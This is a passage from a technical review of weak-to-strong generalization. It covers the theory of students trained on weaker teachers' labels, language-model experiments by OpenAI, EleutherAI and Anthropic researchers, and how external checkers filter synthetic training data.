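Oliveira and Paquette worked out when a student in this model achieves the quadratic gain for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. In this setting, the components fall into groups by degree. Degree 1 contains linear functions of the inputs, and degree 2 adds functions that depend on products of two inputs. Higher degrees have smaller eigenvalues, so the student learns them later. With *d* inputs there are roughly *d^k* components of degree *k*, and a teacher with *d*^α units can learn the degrees below α.

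If the truth has a single degree *k* and α is greater than *k*, the teacher's error shrinks like *d*^(−(α − *k*)) as the number of inputs *d* grows. A student whose training stops at the right time has an error proportional to the square of the teacher's. Medvedev and colleagues' theorem for ReLU networks required a teacher with about *d*^(2*k*) units. For a truth of degree 2 with 100 inputs, ignoring constants, that is 100 million units, while the condition α > *k* requires somewhat more than 10,000.

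The student has some leeway in when to stop training. The next table assumes the true function has degree 2 and the teacher has *d*⁵ units, so the teacher's error shrinks like *d*⁻³. ReLU networks of this kind have no components of odd degree above 1, so the next component after degree 2 has degree 4.

| Highest degree learned before stopping | Student's error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not shrink | Much worse than the teacher |
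| 2 | *d*⁻⁶ | Square of the teacher's error |
| 4 | *d*⁻⁵ | Teacher's error to the power 5/3 |
| 6 | *d*⁻³ | No better than the teacher, apart from a constant factor |

The teacher's errors concentrate in the degrees near the limit of its capacity. A student that trains long enough to learn those degrees copies the errors.

When the truth has components of several degrees, there may be no ideal time to stop training the student. Suppose the truth is almost entirely of degree 2, with a degree-4 component that makes up a share of about *d*⁻⁵, and the teacher again has *d*⁵ units. If the student stops before learning degree 4, it misses that component. If it continues, it also learns the degree-4 errors that the teacher made while fitting the main component. The student's lowest possible error therefore shrinks like *d*⁻⁵, although it could have achieved the full quadratic gain if the truth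 had contained either component alone.

The student still gains substantially in that case. Oliveira and Paquette show that it gains on every mixture of degrees if the teacher has the capacity to learn all of them and the student stops in time. If part of the truth is beyond the teacher's capacity, the gain can disappear. A teacher with *d*³ units, for example, cannot learn degree 4. If a share of the truth proportional to 1/*d* has that degree, the errors of both the teacher and the best student shrink like 1/*d*. The student can then be better only by a constant factor, because early stopping can remove what the teacher wrongly added but cannot recover the degree-4 part.

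These results are exact for the approximate formulas, and apply to real ReLU networks only if the networks' errors follow the formulas as *d* grows. In simulations with 8, 16 and 28 inputs, the errors closely matched the formulas. Oliveira and Paquette disclose that they used language models to generate some of the smaller proofs, including those for the two mixed examples.

### Students that correct a badly tuned teacher

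Early stopping is one form of regularization, which is any restraint that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Another is ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies a teacher and a student that both use ridge regression. The teacher learns from a limited number of noisy ground-truth labels, so it can overfit, and the student learns from the teacher's labels on new inputs.

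The teacher's best penalty is σ²*d*/*n*, where σ² is the noise variance, *d* the number of inputs and *n* the number of training examples. If the teacher's penalty is at least this large, no student can beat the teacher. If the teacher's penalty is smaller, a student with more examples than inputs can always beat the teacher by using a small enough penalty of its own. A student with fewer examples than inputs loses some information about the teacher, and may need a penalty within a certain range or may be unable to beat the teacher at all.

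Take 500 inputs, 2,000 examples for each model and a noise variance of 1, which makes the teacher's best penalty 0.25. Measuring error as the squared distance from the true weights, which have a total square of 1, Moniri and Hassani's formulas give these results:

| Model | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Teacher with almost no penalty | 0.33 |
| Best student of that teacher | 0.26 |
| Teacher with the best penalty | 0.24 |

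The student corrects most of the damage from the teacher's poor tuning, but an engineer would do better to tune the teacher.

In the random-feature model, by contrast, a student can beat a teacher that is already the best fit its features allow. The truth there lies in components that the student learns first, so shrinking the student's fit mostly removes noise. In this ridge model, all the inputs have the same variance and the truth is equally likely to point in any direction, so the student's penalty shrinks the signal as much as the noise.

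Moniri and Hassani confirm this by giving the student a lighter penalty in one direction, which might represent something it learned in pretraining. The student can then beat even a perfectly tuned teacher, but only if that direction correlates closely enough with the truth.

They also analyse networks that can change their features during training. The function to be learned has an easy part, specific to the task, and a hard part, useful for many tasks. Their example is conversation in an unfamiliar language, which requires vocabulary and grammar (easy but specific) and logical reasoning (hard but general). After one training step, the teacher has learned only the easy part. A student that already knows the hard part from pretraining learns the easy part from the teacher and keeps the hard one. The theorem shows that the student's features line up with both parts, but does not show that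 its predictions are more accurate than the teacher's. Longer training on the teacher's labels could also make the student forget the hard part.

### Fewer directions and noisy training

A student sometimes benefits from being able to represent fewer things than its teacher, even if it is the stronger model in other ways. Oliveira and Paquette describe a 2025 analysis by Dong and colleagues of students and teachers whose features span only a few directions. The student inherits the teacher's variance in the directions they share. In directions that only the teacher has, the variance is multiplied by the number of the student's directions divided by the number of pseudolabels. With 100 directions and 10,000 pseudolabels, 1% of it remains. The student needs no early stopping here, because most of the teacher's noise lies in directions that the student cannot represent.

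*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines noise from the training procedure. Engineers usually train with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model after each example or small batch. The random choice and order of examples leave some noise in the finished model. In a linear model that sees each example once, the number of examples has much the same effect as training time. The model learns components whose eigenvalues are above a threshold and leaves the rest almost untouched. If the number of examples rises from 10,000 to a million, the threshold falls by a factor of about 44.

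Wu and colleagues split the student's error into the mismatch between the two models' features, the noise the teacher passes on, and the student's own training error. They argue that a student improves on a weaker teacher when it filters out more noise than it adds. They explain gains by students with the same design as their teachers in the same way, which suggests that the training procedure can sometimes lift a student above its teacher without any difference in size.

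### Fitting wrong labels without harm

A student in the random-feature model trains on unlimited pseudolabels, so fitting them perfectly makes it a copy of the teacher. With limited pseudolabels, a student can fit them all, including the wrong ones, and still be more accurate than its teacher on new inputs. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. It happens when the student memorises each wrong label using details specific to that example, which have little effect on its predictions on other inputs.

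Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, prove that a student can exceed its teacher in convolutional networks that learn their own features. Each of their artificial images has three patches, two with a signal about the correct class and one with only noise. Some signals are easy and others hard. A hard signal for a given class can appear as a pattern or as its exact negative. The teacher is linear, so anything it learns from the pattern cancels what it learns from the negative, and it can only guess on images whose two signals are both hard. The student can use separate ReLU units for the pattern and its negative.

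The student learns the hard signals from images that contain both easy and hard signals. The teacher labels these images correctly because it detects the easy signal, and the student learns to associate the hard signal with the same label. The student can then classify images that contain only hard signals, on which the teacher is right half the time. This resembles correction by expansion, because the mixed images link inputs the teacher can classify to those it cannot.

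Whether overfitting is benign depends on *np*²*s*⁴/(σ⁴*d*), where *n* is the number of pseudolabels, *p* the share of mixed images, *s* the strength of the hard signal, σ the strength of the noise and *d* the size of a patch. The student's error becomes very small when this quantity is above one constant, and remains comparable to the teacher's when it is below another.

In a simulation, 30% of the images had only hard signals and 30% were mixed. The teacher was 85.1% accurate, as expected from a model that guesses on 30% of its inputs.

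| Pseudolabels | Deciding quantity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | The student fits every label and is about as accurate as the teacher |
| 2,000 | 14 | The student fits every label and is more accurate than the teacher |
| 20,000 | 135 | The student is almost perfect early in training, then gets worse |

With 20,000 pseudolabels, early stopping matters again. The student learns the signals before it memorises any noise, and at that point the labels it disagrees with are almost exactly the wrong ones. Oh and colleagues prove that this stopping point exists. They do not prove that the student gets worse afterwards, but they offer an explanation. Once the student fits the correct labels well, those labels have little further influence on its training, so the wrong labels dominate and cause it to unlearn the hard signals.

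They also tested a version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, in which each image contained two digits that were both odd or both even. They made the digits 4 to 9 very faint and surrounded every digit with random noise. The teacher was a network with one hidden layer, and the student was a larger convolutional network.

| Pseudolabels | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
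| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The student's advantage rises and then falls, as the theory predicts. But these are averages of only five runs, and the student's accuracy typically varied by 1 to 4 points between runs. The results are reasonably good evidence of a gain at 1,000 labels but weak evidence of the decline after 1,500.

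### Can a nearly random teacher produce a perfect student?

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) seems to contradict the limit on squared error. Under that limit, a teacher that is barely better than nothing can only produce a student that is barely better too. But according to Oliveira and Paquette's summary of the paper, the teacher's labels become no better than random guesses as the problem grows, while the student, under certain conditions, becomes perfectly accurate.

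Wu and Sahai study classification, where only the sign of a prediction matters if the classes are +1 and −1. The limit is about squared error, which also depends on the prediction's size. A student that always predicts 0.01 times the correct value has 100% accuracy because every prediction has the right sign, but its squared error is 0.99², or about 0.98, which is almost as bad as always predicting zero.

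This shows that a student can be perfect by one measure and almost useless by the other. Removing the conflict requires a teacher that meets the theorem's conditions but is also nearly random in accuracy, which is possible. Suppose the teacher's prediction is 0.01 times the correct class plus unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.0995, so that no rescaling would improve its predictions. If the noise is Gaussian, the results are as follows.

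| Model | Squared error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.990 | 54% |
| Student that keeps a tenth of the noise | 0.980 | 84% |
| Student that removes all the noise | 0.980 | 100% |

When the teacher's error is 0.99, the student's squared error cannot be lower than 0.90. Both students' errors are well above that limit, so a teacher that is 54% accurate can produce a perfect classifier without violating the theorem.

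The earlier results on random errors work the same way. If a teacher's labels are right 60% of the time and its errors are random, the prediction that best fits the labels is 0.2 times the correct class. This prediction has a squared error of 0.64, but its sign is always right.

The limit doesn't apply to the labels when the teacher passes on only its chosen class. The theorem requires a teacher whose squared error can't be reduced by shrinking all its outputs towards zero, but shrinking would reduce the error of nearly random labels of +1 and −1.

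The choice of measure therefore explains why the two results are compatible, but not why Wu and Sahai's student succeeds, because the student must still separate a weak signal from much stronger noise. Moniri and Hassani attribute its success to features better aligned with the truth than the teacher's, so the result depends on more than size.

For tasks with numerical answers, such as predicting how soluble a molecule is, the size of a prediction matters and the limit on squared error applies in full. A student whose every prediction was 1% of the correct value would be useless to a chemist who didn't know to multiply by 100.

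## Do language models trained on weaker models' labels behave as the theories predict?

Language models trained on a weaker model's labels usually become more accurate than their teacher. On standard language tasks, they often close about half of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy they would reach if trained on correct labels. As the theories predict, their gains shrink when the teacher's errors are easy to copy or when training goes on too long. But most of these experiments cannot show how much the student learned from the labels, because its pretraining may already have covered the task.

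A third explanation, besides inductive bias and the correction of random errors, is that the student retrieves knowledge from pretraining, which researchers call elicitation. For example, a pretrained model may already be able to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, so the pseudolabels only have to indicate that this is the ability the engineer wants. Elicitation overlaps with inductive bias, since pretraining is a source of both. But a student with a helpful bias still has to learn the rule from the labels, while a student that retrieves knowledge only has to find which of its existing abilities fits them.

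### OpenAI's three kinds of task

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. The teacher learned each task from one set of examples, then labelled a separate set for the student.

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. The researchers turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions with roughly equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores 50%. The chess task was to find the best move in a puzzle. In reward modelling, a step in training assistants such as ChatGPT, the task was to predict which of two responses a human rater had preferred.

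| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student with the same teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, up to 40% or more when the models are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | PGR stays low |

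In chess, training on a much weaker teacher's labels also sometimes left the student solving fewer puzzles than it had before. The models had processed many chess games in pretraining and could solve some puzzles before this training. PGR does not measure this loss, because it compares the student with its teacher and not with the same model before training.

A chain of students worked better in chess. The smallest model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still, up to the largest. The final student's accuracy kept rising with its size instead of levelling off. The random-feature theory predicts almost no gain from chains, but here each student also had more pretraining than the last. The same method helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

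Reward modelling did improve when Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and responses, without telling it which responses the raters had preferred. PGR rose by 10 to 20 points. The student received no extra labels, so the improvement must have come from better representations of the text. However, some of the responses came from people or stronger models, and the student may have learned from them what a good response looks like.

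### Trusting the student more than its teacher

When the smallest teachers trained the largest students on the language tasks, the median PGR was about 25%. Burns and colleagues raised it to nearly 80% with a modified training objective, the confidence loss. It replaces each pseudolabel with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1.

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own answer, rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose the teacher gives a review a 20% probability of being favourable, but the student classifies it as favourable, which counts as 1. As α rises, the target moves from 0.2 to 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so training ends up pushing the student towards its own answer.

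The confidence loss can only help if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its teacher. The smaller students, which had less of an advantage over their teachers, did slightly worse with the loss than without it. The loss's success with large students therefore supports inductive bias or retrieval as the explanation more than averaging. The method also uses one fact about the ground truth, that half the answers in each batch should be positive, although this made a significant difference in only a few settings.

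Ordinary training lasted too long for many students. In reward modelling, students much larger than their teachers often improved at first and then got worse before they had seen every example once. They could not have been memorising repeated examples, so they were probably learning patterns in the teacher's mistakes. This fits the theory of early stopping.

Using correct labels to choose the best point to stop training raised PGR by about 5 points in reward modelling and 15 points on the language tasks. An engineer without correct labels could stop when the student best matched the teacher on unseen examples, but this gained only about a third of the 15 points.

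In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in much smaller models. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia students to pick the less harmful of two responses, using 4,000 pairs labelled by the smallest model in each family. With more passes through the data, the students' accuracy fell towards their teacher's, and the largest student, GPT-2-XL, ended below its teacher's 90.95%. A perfect copy of the teacher would have matched that figure, so GPT-2-XL must have added errors of its own, perhaps by memorising individual labels.

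Yao and colleagues also measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Larger students tended to be worse calibrated. Longer training improved their calibration but lowered their accuracy, so monitoring calibration alone would have led to training for too long.

A student's calibration error, on a scale from 0 to 2, provably differs from its teacher's by at most 2√(1 − e^(−*D*)), where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions. This explains why the two errors converge as the student copies its teacher more closely. But the bound is loose, since even a divergence of 0.05 allows a difference of 0.44.

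### Errors that are easy or hard to copy

Burns and colleagues tested the effect of error patterns with a set of science questions. They trained simple linear classifiers on the internal features of one pretrained model. The student could use all the features, while the teacher could use only some, so the student could copy the teacher exactly.

| Teacher's errors | Result |
|---|---|
| Errors of a classifier that uses only some of the features | The student is barely more accurate than the teacher |
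| The same number of errors, placed at random | The student is much more accurate than the teacher |
| Errors of a classifier with 300 features, plus random errors | The student is about as accurate as that classifier was before the random errors |

The student had the same features each time, so differences in pretrained knowledge cannot explain the results. Averaging removed the random errors and left the systematic ones. The experiment also shows a limit to retrieval, because a student with features that would support a more accurate answer can still copy its teacher's errors if they are easy enough to represent.

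The researchers then fine-tuned whole language models on labels with different kinds of artificial error. When the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, the students learned the errors very quickly. When the errors were random, accuracy often improved throughout training. Errors from a real teacher had an effect between these two, with accuracy improving at first and then declining. So the real errors had patterns that the students could learn, but the students learned them later than the truth, as the inductive-bias account predicts.

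Larger students also repeated fewer of their teachers' errors, although they had more capacity to copy them and training rewarded them for doing so. With two classes, repeating fewer errors is the same as correcting more of them, so this is not separate evidence of improvement. But the result suggests that better pretraining makes a weak model's mistakes harder to fit, at least with limited data.

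### Reproductions with open models

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model as the teacher and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the student. Four of the 25 datasets were so easy that every model scored almost perfectly. PGR was positive on the other 21.

The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the evidence for a typical benefit was weak (*p* = 0.135 and 0.079 on two statistical tests). This is consistent with Burns and colleagues, who found little effect at similar model sizes.

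EleutherAI also tried to clean the teacher's labels using the student's internal features. One method dropped the 10% of labels that conflicted most with the labels of similar examples, and another replaced every label with the average of its 50 nearest neighbours. Both did worse overall than ordinary training. Averaging over neighbours should remove errors scattered at random among similar examples, so either the teacher's errors were clustered or fine-tuning had already removed most of the random ones.

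EleutherAI suggested that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a more recent paper by Wen, Qiu and colleagues published by the AI company Anthropic, found much more room for improvement on a different task, predicting which chat responses people prefer. The experiment used a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a newer student, Qwen3-4B-Base. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, close to the weak results that Burns and colleagues had on the same kind of task.

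The researchers then had nine AI agents search for better methods, and within five days the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, so they selected their methods with help from the ground truth. Like ground-truth early stopping, the result shows what the student can do, but an engineer with only a weak teacher could not select methods this way.

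Some of the agents' methods rely explicitly on retrieval. One reached a PGR of 0.78 by using Bayes' rule to combine the untrained student's own preferences with the teacher's labels, giving the teacher less weight on examples where it seemed unreliable. When the researchers tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, the improvement was only 0.5 points, within the margin of error. They attributed this to the preferences extracted from the model before training, which they said were too weak to correct many labels.

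Another of the agents' methods relied heavily on the answers the student gave before training. It worked for checking mathematics but failed for checking computer code, where those answers were much less accurate. Methods that draw on abilities the student already has apparently fail when those abilities are weak.

### Does a different teacher help more?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether the similarity of two models before training predicts how much the student will gain. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtract the agreement expected by chance:

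similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose a teacher is 80% accurate on a two-class task and a student is 75% accurate. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of questions. If they actually agree on 79%, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.4. A similarity of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. The full measure also accounts for the models' confidence in each answer.

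Goel and colleagues paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained all 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks, using the confidence loss. Students improved more when they were less similar to their teachers, and the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85. Much of this correlation reflected differences in accuracy, because an inaccurate student differs more from its teacher and has more to gain. With the accuracy gap held constant, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity explained about 12% of the remaining variation in the gains.

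The average accuracies were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Best possible combination of the teacher and the student trained on correct labels | 89.2% |

These averages correspond to a PGR of 46%. To find where the gain came from, Goel and colleagues compared the weakly trained student with its teacher and with a version of the student trained on correct labels. When the teacher was wrong and that version was right, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time, which they attribute to elicitation. When the teacher was right and that version was wrong, the weakly trained student was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to complementary knowledge passing from teacher to student.

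They do not divide the gain between the two sources, but the split can be roughly estimated from the table. If the last row counts every question that at least one of the two models gets right, elicitation applies to about 10% of questions and complementary knowledge to about 3%. The student would then get about 7.2 points of its accuracy from elicitation and 1.2 from complementary knowledge. Only elicitation can lift it above the teacher, because the teacher already gets the other questions right.

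Even so, the 71.9% does not prove that the answers came from pretraining. A student that averages out random errors also comes to resemble one trained on correct labels. The small network that learned to read digits from mostly wrong labels had no pretraining, yet this method would count its corrections as elicitation. Averaging could also explain the correlation with similarity, because the teacher's random errors make the two models less similar and are the easiest to correct. Some of the right answers behind the 42.2% may have been luck, since guessing on a two-class question scores 50%.

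Goel and colleagues studied 130 language models and found, as Kim and colleagues did, that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, future teachers and students may have less to gain from each other's differences.

### Why the most accurate teacher may not be the best

In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, larger and more accurate teachers produced better students. Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a more accurate teacher can also produce a worse student. As in the misfit theory, their student learns only the part of a teacher's error that it can represent. Suppose the student can represent the truth, and one teacher has a squared error of 0.30, of which the student can represent only 0.05, while another has a squared error of 0.10, all of which the student can represent. The student ends with an error of 0.05 after learning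 from the less accurate teacher and 0.10 after learning from the more accurate one.

Comparing the models' outputs does not always show which teacher is better. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the teachers, the students and all their predictions are identical, and only the truth differs. A student's squared error is 1 higher than its teacher's in one situation and 3 lower in the other. No method can distinguish the two situations without correct labels, even with unlimited unlabelled data. A limited number of correct labels can be enough to choose the better teacher, and the number needed depends on how many teachers there are and how they differ, not on the student's size.

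The theorems apply to students that learn linearly from fixed features and do not cover full fine-tuning of a language model. They are compatible with the results of Yao and colleagues. Models from one family, trained on similar data, may make similar kinds of errors, in which case the more accurate teacher passes on fewer of them. A teacher's accuracy is likely to be a worse guide to the student's accuracy when the teachers are as different as a language model, a keyword rule and a human expert.

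Li and Cai place *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) in a group of analyses in which a student inherits its teacher's errors where their internal features overlap and reduces them elsewhere. The paper also offers measures that predict trends in students' performance without correct labels, under particular assumptions about the features. These assumptions are needed because unlabelled data alone does not provide enough information for such predictions.

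### Separating retrieval from learning

The strongest evidence for retrieval comes from experiments in which Burns and colleagues gave models only five labelled examples in a prompt, without changing the models' parameters. With correct labels, the largest models did about as well on many tasks as they did after fine-tuning. With a weak teacher's labels, the largest students did as well as or better than they did after ordinary fine-tuning on that teacher's labels. Five examples, some possibly mislabelled, are too few to average out errors or to teach a model to answer science questions, so the students must have been able to do most of these tasks already.

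Burns and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call pretraining leakage. The pretraining text very probably included questions much like those in their science dataset, along with good answers written by people. Those people were in effect additional teachers, and better ones than the small model that supplied the labels, so a student that exceeds the small model has not exceeded everyone it learned from.

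Their experiment with AlexNet as the teacher partly avoids the problem. The students' features came from DINO, a method that learns from images without class labels, so the students had never seen the answers. They still beat AlexNet. This supports the inductive bias explanation, because features that place similar images close together make the correct classes easier to learn than AlexNet's mistakes. But the result is for images, and the researchers trained only a linear layer on the features.

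A better control for language models would change only the pretraining. An experimenter could pretrain two students of the same size on the same text, but remove everything related to the task from one student's copy. Both would then train on the same weak teacher's labels. If only the student pretrained on task-related text beat the teacher, the gain would come from retrieval. If both did, the experimenter could repeat the test with the teacher's errors moved to random inputs. Similar gains would suggest that the students had treated the original errors as noise. Larger gains with the random errors would mean that the original errors had a pattern, which the students had partly learned.

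Inventing a new task is easier than removing every trace of an existing one from a huge collection of text. Abreu and colleagues did something similar when they trained GPT-2 on facts about fictional people. But their simulated experts made mostly independent errors, so the experiment provides little evidence about systematic errors.

A weak teacher can more easily train an accurate student when the student has already learned the needed rule in pretraining. Suppose a student has learned two rules for judging answers to science questions, one based on whether the answer is correct and the other on whether it sounds confident. A 70% accurate teacher's labels match the first rule 70% of the time. If they match the second only 55% of the time, the student can identify the right rule and apply it far more accurately than the teacher does. For a task that no pretraining data covers, the student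 has no such rule to choose and must learn one from the labels, which also convey the teacher's systematic errors.

A student model may copy its teacher's errors more easily when the teacher is a person. Burns and colleagues point out that their students weren't specially trained to predict what small models would say, whereas a model pretrained on human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes.

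One of their chess experiments shows how labels can bring out an ability without extending it. They fine-tuned models on the correct moves for easy puzzles only. The models improved on average across all puzzles, and often on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training. On puzzles rated 2000 or higher, the models did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse.

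## What does an external checker add to a teacher's outputs?

An external checker can filter a teacher's mostly wrong answers into a mostly right set. A student that trains on the accepted answers can become much more accurate than the teacher. But the checker cannot accept a right answer that the teacher never gives, and the student can learn any errors the checker lets through.

The teacher answers many questions, sometimes several times each. A checker, such as a software test, a proof verifier or a human judge, accepts or rejects each answer, and the student trains only on the accepted ones. The checker doesn't need to be able to answer the questions itself. For example, a program that can only multiply can check whether two numbers are factors of a third. The checker's decisions add information that the teacher's outputs did not contain.

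### How accurate are the accepted answers?

Let *a* be the teacher's accuracy, φ the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and ψ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The accuracy of the accepted set is then

*a*φ / (*a*φ + (1 − *a*)ψ).

Suppose the teacher is right 40% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 400 are right and 360 of these pass, while 600 are wrong and 60 of these pass. The student gets 420 answers, of which about 86% are right.

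Keeping only the answers the checker accepts multiplies the odds that an answer is right by φ/ψ, the rate at which it accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. That ratio is nine here, so odds of 2 to 3 become 6 to 1. If the two rates are equal, the checker only makes the dataset smaller. The next table shows the results of using the same checker with other teachers.

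| Teacher's accuracy | Share of answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 8% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 40% | 42% | 86% |
| 80% | 74% | 97% |

A stricter checker might accept 50% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. From the 40% accurate teacher's 1,000 answers, it would accept 206, of which 97% are right. The lenient checker accepts 420, of which 86% are right. Which set is better depends on whether the teacher's answers or the student's training examples are limited. If the task has two classes and the remaining errors are random, Angluin and Laird's formula gives a rough comparison. When a fraction η of the accepted labels is wrong, each label is worth (1 − 2η)² correct ones, so the lenient checker's set is worth about 214 correct labels and the strict checker's about 183. The lenient checker is slightly better if the engineer has only these 1,000 answers.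 If the teacher can produce unlimited answers but the student can train on only 420, the strict checker is much better, because its 420 labels are worth about 373 correct ones.

### When filtered labels are as good as correct ones

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked when a student trained on accepted labels does as well as one trained on correct labels. Model collapse is the decline in quality that can occur when models train on the outputs of other models. Their theorem covers two-class tasks in which the inputs of each class form a cloud of points and the student is a linear classifier. With unlimited labels, the outcome depends on whether the teacher's error rate *p* is below a threshold:

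*p*\* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

The student agrees with the best possible classifier on every input when *p* is below the threshold *p*\*, and learns the exact opposite when *p* is above it. The condition *p* < *p*\* is the same as (1 − *p*)φ > *p*ψ, meaning that the accepted set contains more right labels than wrong ones. Without a checker the threshold is 50%, as it was for random errors with two classes. It rises to 90% with the checker in the example and to 100% with a perfect checker.

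A threshold of 90% is less remarkable than it sounds. If a teacher choosing between two classes is wrong 85% of the time, reversing all its labels makes 85% of them right. The checker shows whether the labels should be reversed.

The jump from perfect to useless occurs only with unlimited data. Feng and colleagues also simulated limited data, using checkers that were linear rules at angles of 0, 7.5 and 15 degrees from the true rule. With the perfect checker, the student did as well as one trained on correct labels at every dataset size. Less accurate checkers generally produced worse students, but with the 15-degree checker the student did best on about 10,000 accepted labels and got worse with more. A likely reason is that adding labels first reduces the error due to chance, which is most of the student's error when labels are few, and then makes the student reproduce the checker's error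 more exactly. An engineer with a weak checker may therefore get a better student by limiting the amount of data.

### Eigenvalues and news summaries

Feng and colleagues tested the theory on a task with exact answers. They trained a transformer on 200,000 matrices to calculate eigenvalues (a standard set of numbers that describe the matrix), and counted an answer as right if it was within 1% of the true value. The model then produced several candidate answers for each new matrix.

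| Candidates per matrix | Best candidate is right | Model's preferred candidate is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 34.9% | 19.7% |
| 10 | 43.1% | 19.5% |
| 25 | 53.2% | 19.3% |
| 50 | 60.4% | 19.2% |

With 50 candidates per matrix, the model produced a right answer for three times as many matrices as with one. A checker could identify the right candidate, which the model could not do itself.

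In the training experiment, this transformer was the teacher and gave one answer per matrix. A new transformer trained on 10 million of its unchecked answers, 50 times as many examples as the teacher was trained on, was less accurate than the teacher. When a perfect checker removed the wrong answers, the student was nearly twice as accurate as the teacher. The researchers also tried checkers that accepted every right answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. With the largest dataset, students overtook the teacher at a *p*\* of about 0.65, which corresponds to accepting 54% of wrong answers. About 32% of the accepted answers would then be right.

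So even a poor checker can be enough. The theorem would put the threshold higher, at the teacher's error rate of about 0.80, but it assumes two classes. Here an answer can be wrong in many ways, and some wrong answers are only slightly outside the 1% tolerance.

The other experiment used news summaries. The researchers fine-tuned the teacher, a language model called Llama-2-7B, on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professionally written summaries. The teacher then summarised all the articles, and students trained on a selection of its summaries. The score was a summary's word overlap with the professional one.

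| How the training summaries were selected | Student's result |
|---|---|
| At random | Worse than the teacher with an equal amount of data, close to it with more |
| By overlap with the professional summary | Better than the teacher at every selection rate |
| By Llama-3, a newer model that writes better summaries | About the same as random selection |
| By the teacher's own confidence | Better than the teacher |

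When the checker that used the professional summaries kept only the best eighth of the teacher's summaries, the student beat a model trained on all the professional ones. But this checker had a professional summary for every article, and engineers who need synthetic data usually don't have those.

Llama-3's failure shows that a better writer is not necessarily a better checker. A checker must separate this particular teacher's good outputs from its bad ones, and Feng and colleagues point out that Llama-3 was less closely correlated with text written by Llama-2. Selecting outputs by the teacher's own confidence succeeded, apparently without outside help. Feng and colleagues explain that this selection favoured articles that were easy to learn from, out of a much larger pool than the teacher had trained on. The students' results generally followed *p*\*, so an engineer could use it to compare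 checkers before training any student, although estimating it requires some correct answers.

### The effect of a biased checker

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, object that treating a teacher's outputs as correct labels with added noise ignores how a model's errors depend on its inputs. They instead study linear regression, where the teacher estimates the true coefficients from a limited number of real examples and then generates answers. The checker has its own estimate of the coefficients and accepts answers close enough to that estimate's predictions. The checker's bias is the distance between its estimate and the true coefficients.

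The student's error has three parts: random variation in the accepted answers, the share of the teacher's random error that survives the checker, and the bias that the checker introduces. More accepted answers remove only the random variation. With unlimited answers, and leaving out a cross term that is small when the bias is small, the error in each coefficient is

student's error ≈ *b*² + *m*² × teacher's error,

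where *b* depends on the checker's bias and *m*, which is between 0 and 1, measures how much of the teacher's random error survives.

Suppose *m* is 0.8 and *b*² is 0.0025. If the teacher's error is 0.01, the student's is 0.0089. If the teacher's error is only 0.001, the student's is about 0.0031, three times as large. The same slightly biased checker therefore reduces error when the teacher was trained on little real data but increases it when the teacher was trained on a lot. In this example, one round of filtering with an unbiased checker would still leave 64% of the teacher's error.

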